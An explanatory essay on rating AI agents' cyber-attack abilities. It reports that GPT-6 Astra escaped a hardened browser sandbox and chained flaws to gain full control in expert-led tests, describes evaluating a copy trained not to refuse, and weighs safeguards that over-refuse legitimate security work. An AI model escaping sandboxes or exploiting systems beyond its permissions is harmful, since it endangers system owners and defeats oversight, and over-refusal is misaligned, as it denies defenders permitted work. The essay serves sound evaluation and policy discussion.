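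By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

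These successes are strong evidence that the model could attack those systems. Concluding that it could attack "many" systems requires judgement. So does concluding that it could work without human help, because OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model.

Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the model succeeded at least once in nine of the firm's ten long attack scenarios. Irregular may have chosen harder targets than OpenAI or used weaker elicitation. If the two companies tested comparable systems, OpenAI's successes should count for more, because a success shows that the model is capable of such an attack even if it fails in other tests.

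The Critical rating is itself only a lower bound. It places GPT-6 Astra above a line without estimating how far above.

### How a ceiling goes out of date

An estimate of the upper limit applies to one model with the tools, scaffolds and prices available at the time of testing, all of which can change even if the model doesn't. A customer can connect a toolkit released after the tests. If token prices halve, an attacker can run the agent twice as long for the same money. A new scaffold that summarises long conversations better may let an agent work for a day when it used to lose track of its task after an hour.

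The EU code accounts for this by requiring a developer to update its report to the regulator when it has good reason to think the original safety argument no longer holds. The code's examples include access to additional tools, more computation at run time, and new ways of building the model into products. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed. This last exception doesn't quite suit agents, because the tools around an unchanged model may have improved greatly, though the examples above partly make up for this.

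Organisations that defend networks have the same problem with their own documents, so Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre advised them in December 2026 to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, Help Net Security reports.

Suppose the library's contractor wrote such an analysis in 2025 and concluded that nobody would bother to steal the member list, because a skilled person would need a week to get at it. She also noted that the library keeps a backup on a disk in a locked drawer. An agent that could do the skilled person's work overnight for $200 would undermine her conclusion about theft, but not her point about the backup. Reviewing the analysis means finding the conclusions that depend on what an attacker's time costs. The year an analysis was written is a crude test of whether it needs this review, since one from January 2026 also predates Mythos Preview.

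Much of Haigh's advice doesn't require an accurate estimate of agents' upper limit. He recommends removing unnecessary connections to the internet, repairing flaws within hours instead of days, and taking old systems offline if nobody can monitor or update them. These measures make an attack harder whether the attacker is a weak agent, a strong one or a person. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that none of this advice is new but said it has become more urgent.

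### What useful documentation would state

A sentence such as "the model cannot carry out a full network attack" claims more than any test can show, and it doesn't tell a reader when to stop believing it. A better statement would give the conditions along with the result. The table shows how that might look for an invented agent that failed one simulated attack:

| Item | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
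| Model version | The version released on 3 March, plus a copy trained not to refuse |
| Tools and scaffold | Command line and Python; a public scaffold that summarises old text; no internet access |
| Permissions | An ordinary user's account on one machine inside the network |
| Budget | 50 million tokens and 24 hours per attempt |
| Attempts and result | 30 attempts, no successes; true rate below about 10% under these conditions |
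| Elicitation | Two teams for four weeks each; no fine-tuning |
| Safeguards | Developer's filters off; automatic defences on; no human defenders |
| Test again if | The model changes, it gets a new kind of tool, the affordable budget grows fivefold, or six months pass |

Permissions should have their own row because the same agent has a much easier task with an administrator's password. The entry on tools should describe what the tools can do together as well as individually. A program such as ACaM, which derives an agent's abilities from its code, could supply part of that description.

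The last row matters most to a reader who finds the document a year later. The EU code similarly requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail. They must also explain how they elicited the model's abilities and provide at least five random samples from each relevant test. These samples would let a regulator notice a scaffold that hides half the output. But most of this information goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries only where necessary under the code.

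Publishing a full description of the best scaffold would help attackers build it. But the budget, the number of attempts and the conditions for retesting would hardly help them, and readers can't interpret the score without these details.

### Whether hidden ability makes ratings meaningless

A sceptic could object that if failure never proves inability, any model might have undetected Critical skills, so a cautious evaluator would have to give every model the highest rating. The ratings would then no longer distinguish between models, and defenders would lose access to useful software because of abilities that nobody has observed.

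The objection succeeds against anyone who treats "we can't rule it out" as sufficient by itself, since that standard would put the agent that looks for the library's backups in the Critical category. Evaluators can instead ask what a realistic attacker could achieve with a given model in the next six months, and the evidence on that question differs enormously between models. One model may fail at school-level puzzles even after two teams have worked on it and further training has revealed no hidden ability, while another may already build working exploits for a modern browser. Neither has a proven upper limit, but it would be absurd to give them the same rating.

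The concern that safeguards burden defenders is harder to dismiss. OpenAI expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. It warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't look related to security.

Even an accurate filter will mostly stop honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are attackers, and a filter stops 90% of them and 2% of everyone else. It stops 90 attackers and 1,998 honest users, so about 96% of the people it stops are honest. If many of these are security staff trying to fix flaws, the filter could do more harm than good.

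That is a reason to narrow precautions and let them expire. A developer can give vetted defenders fuller access, as OpenAI planned to do through Daybreak Blue, and can reduce the safety margin when independent teams have tried hard and found nothing. An operator can also limit what the agent can reach instead of guessing at its skill. The library could do this by cutting its agent off from the network, although the agent could then no longer send overdue notices.
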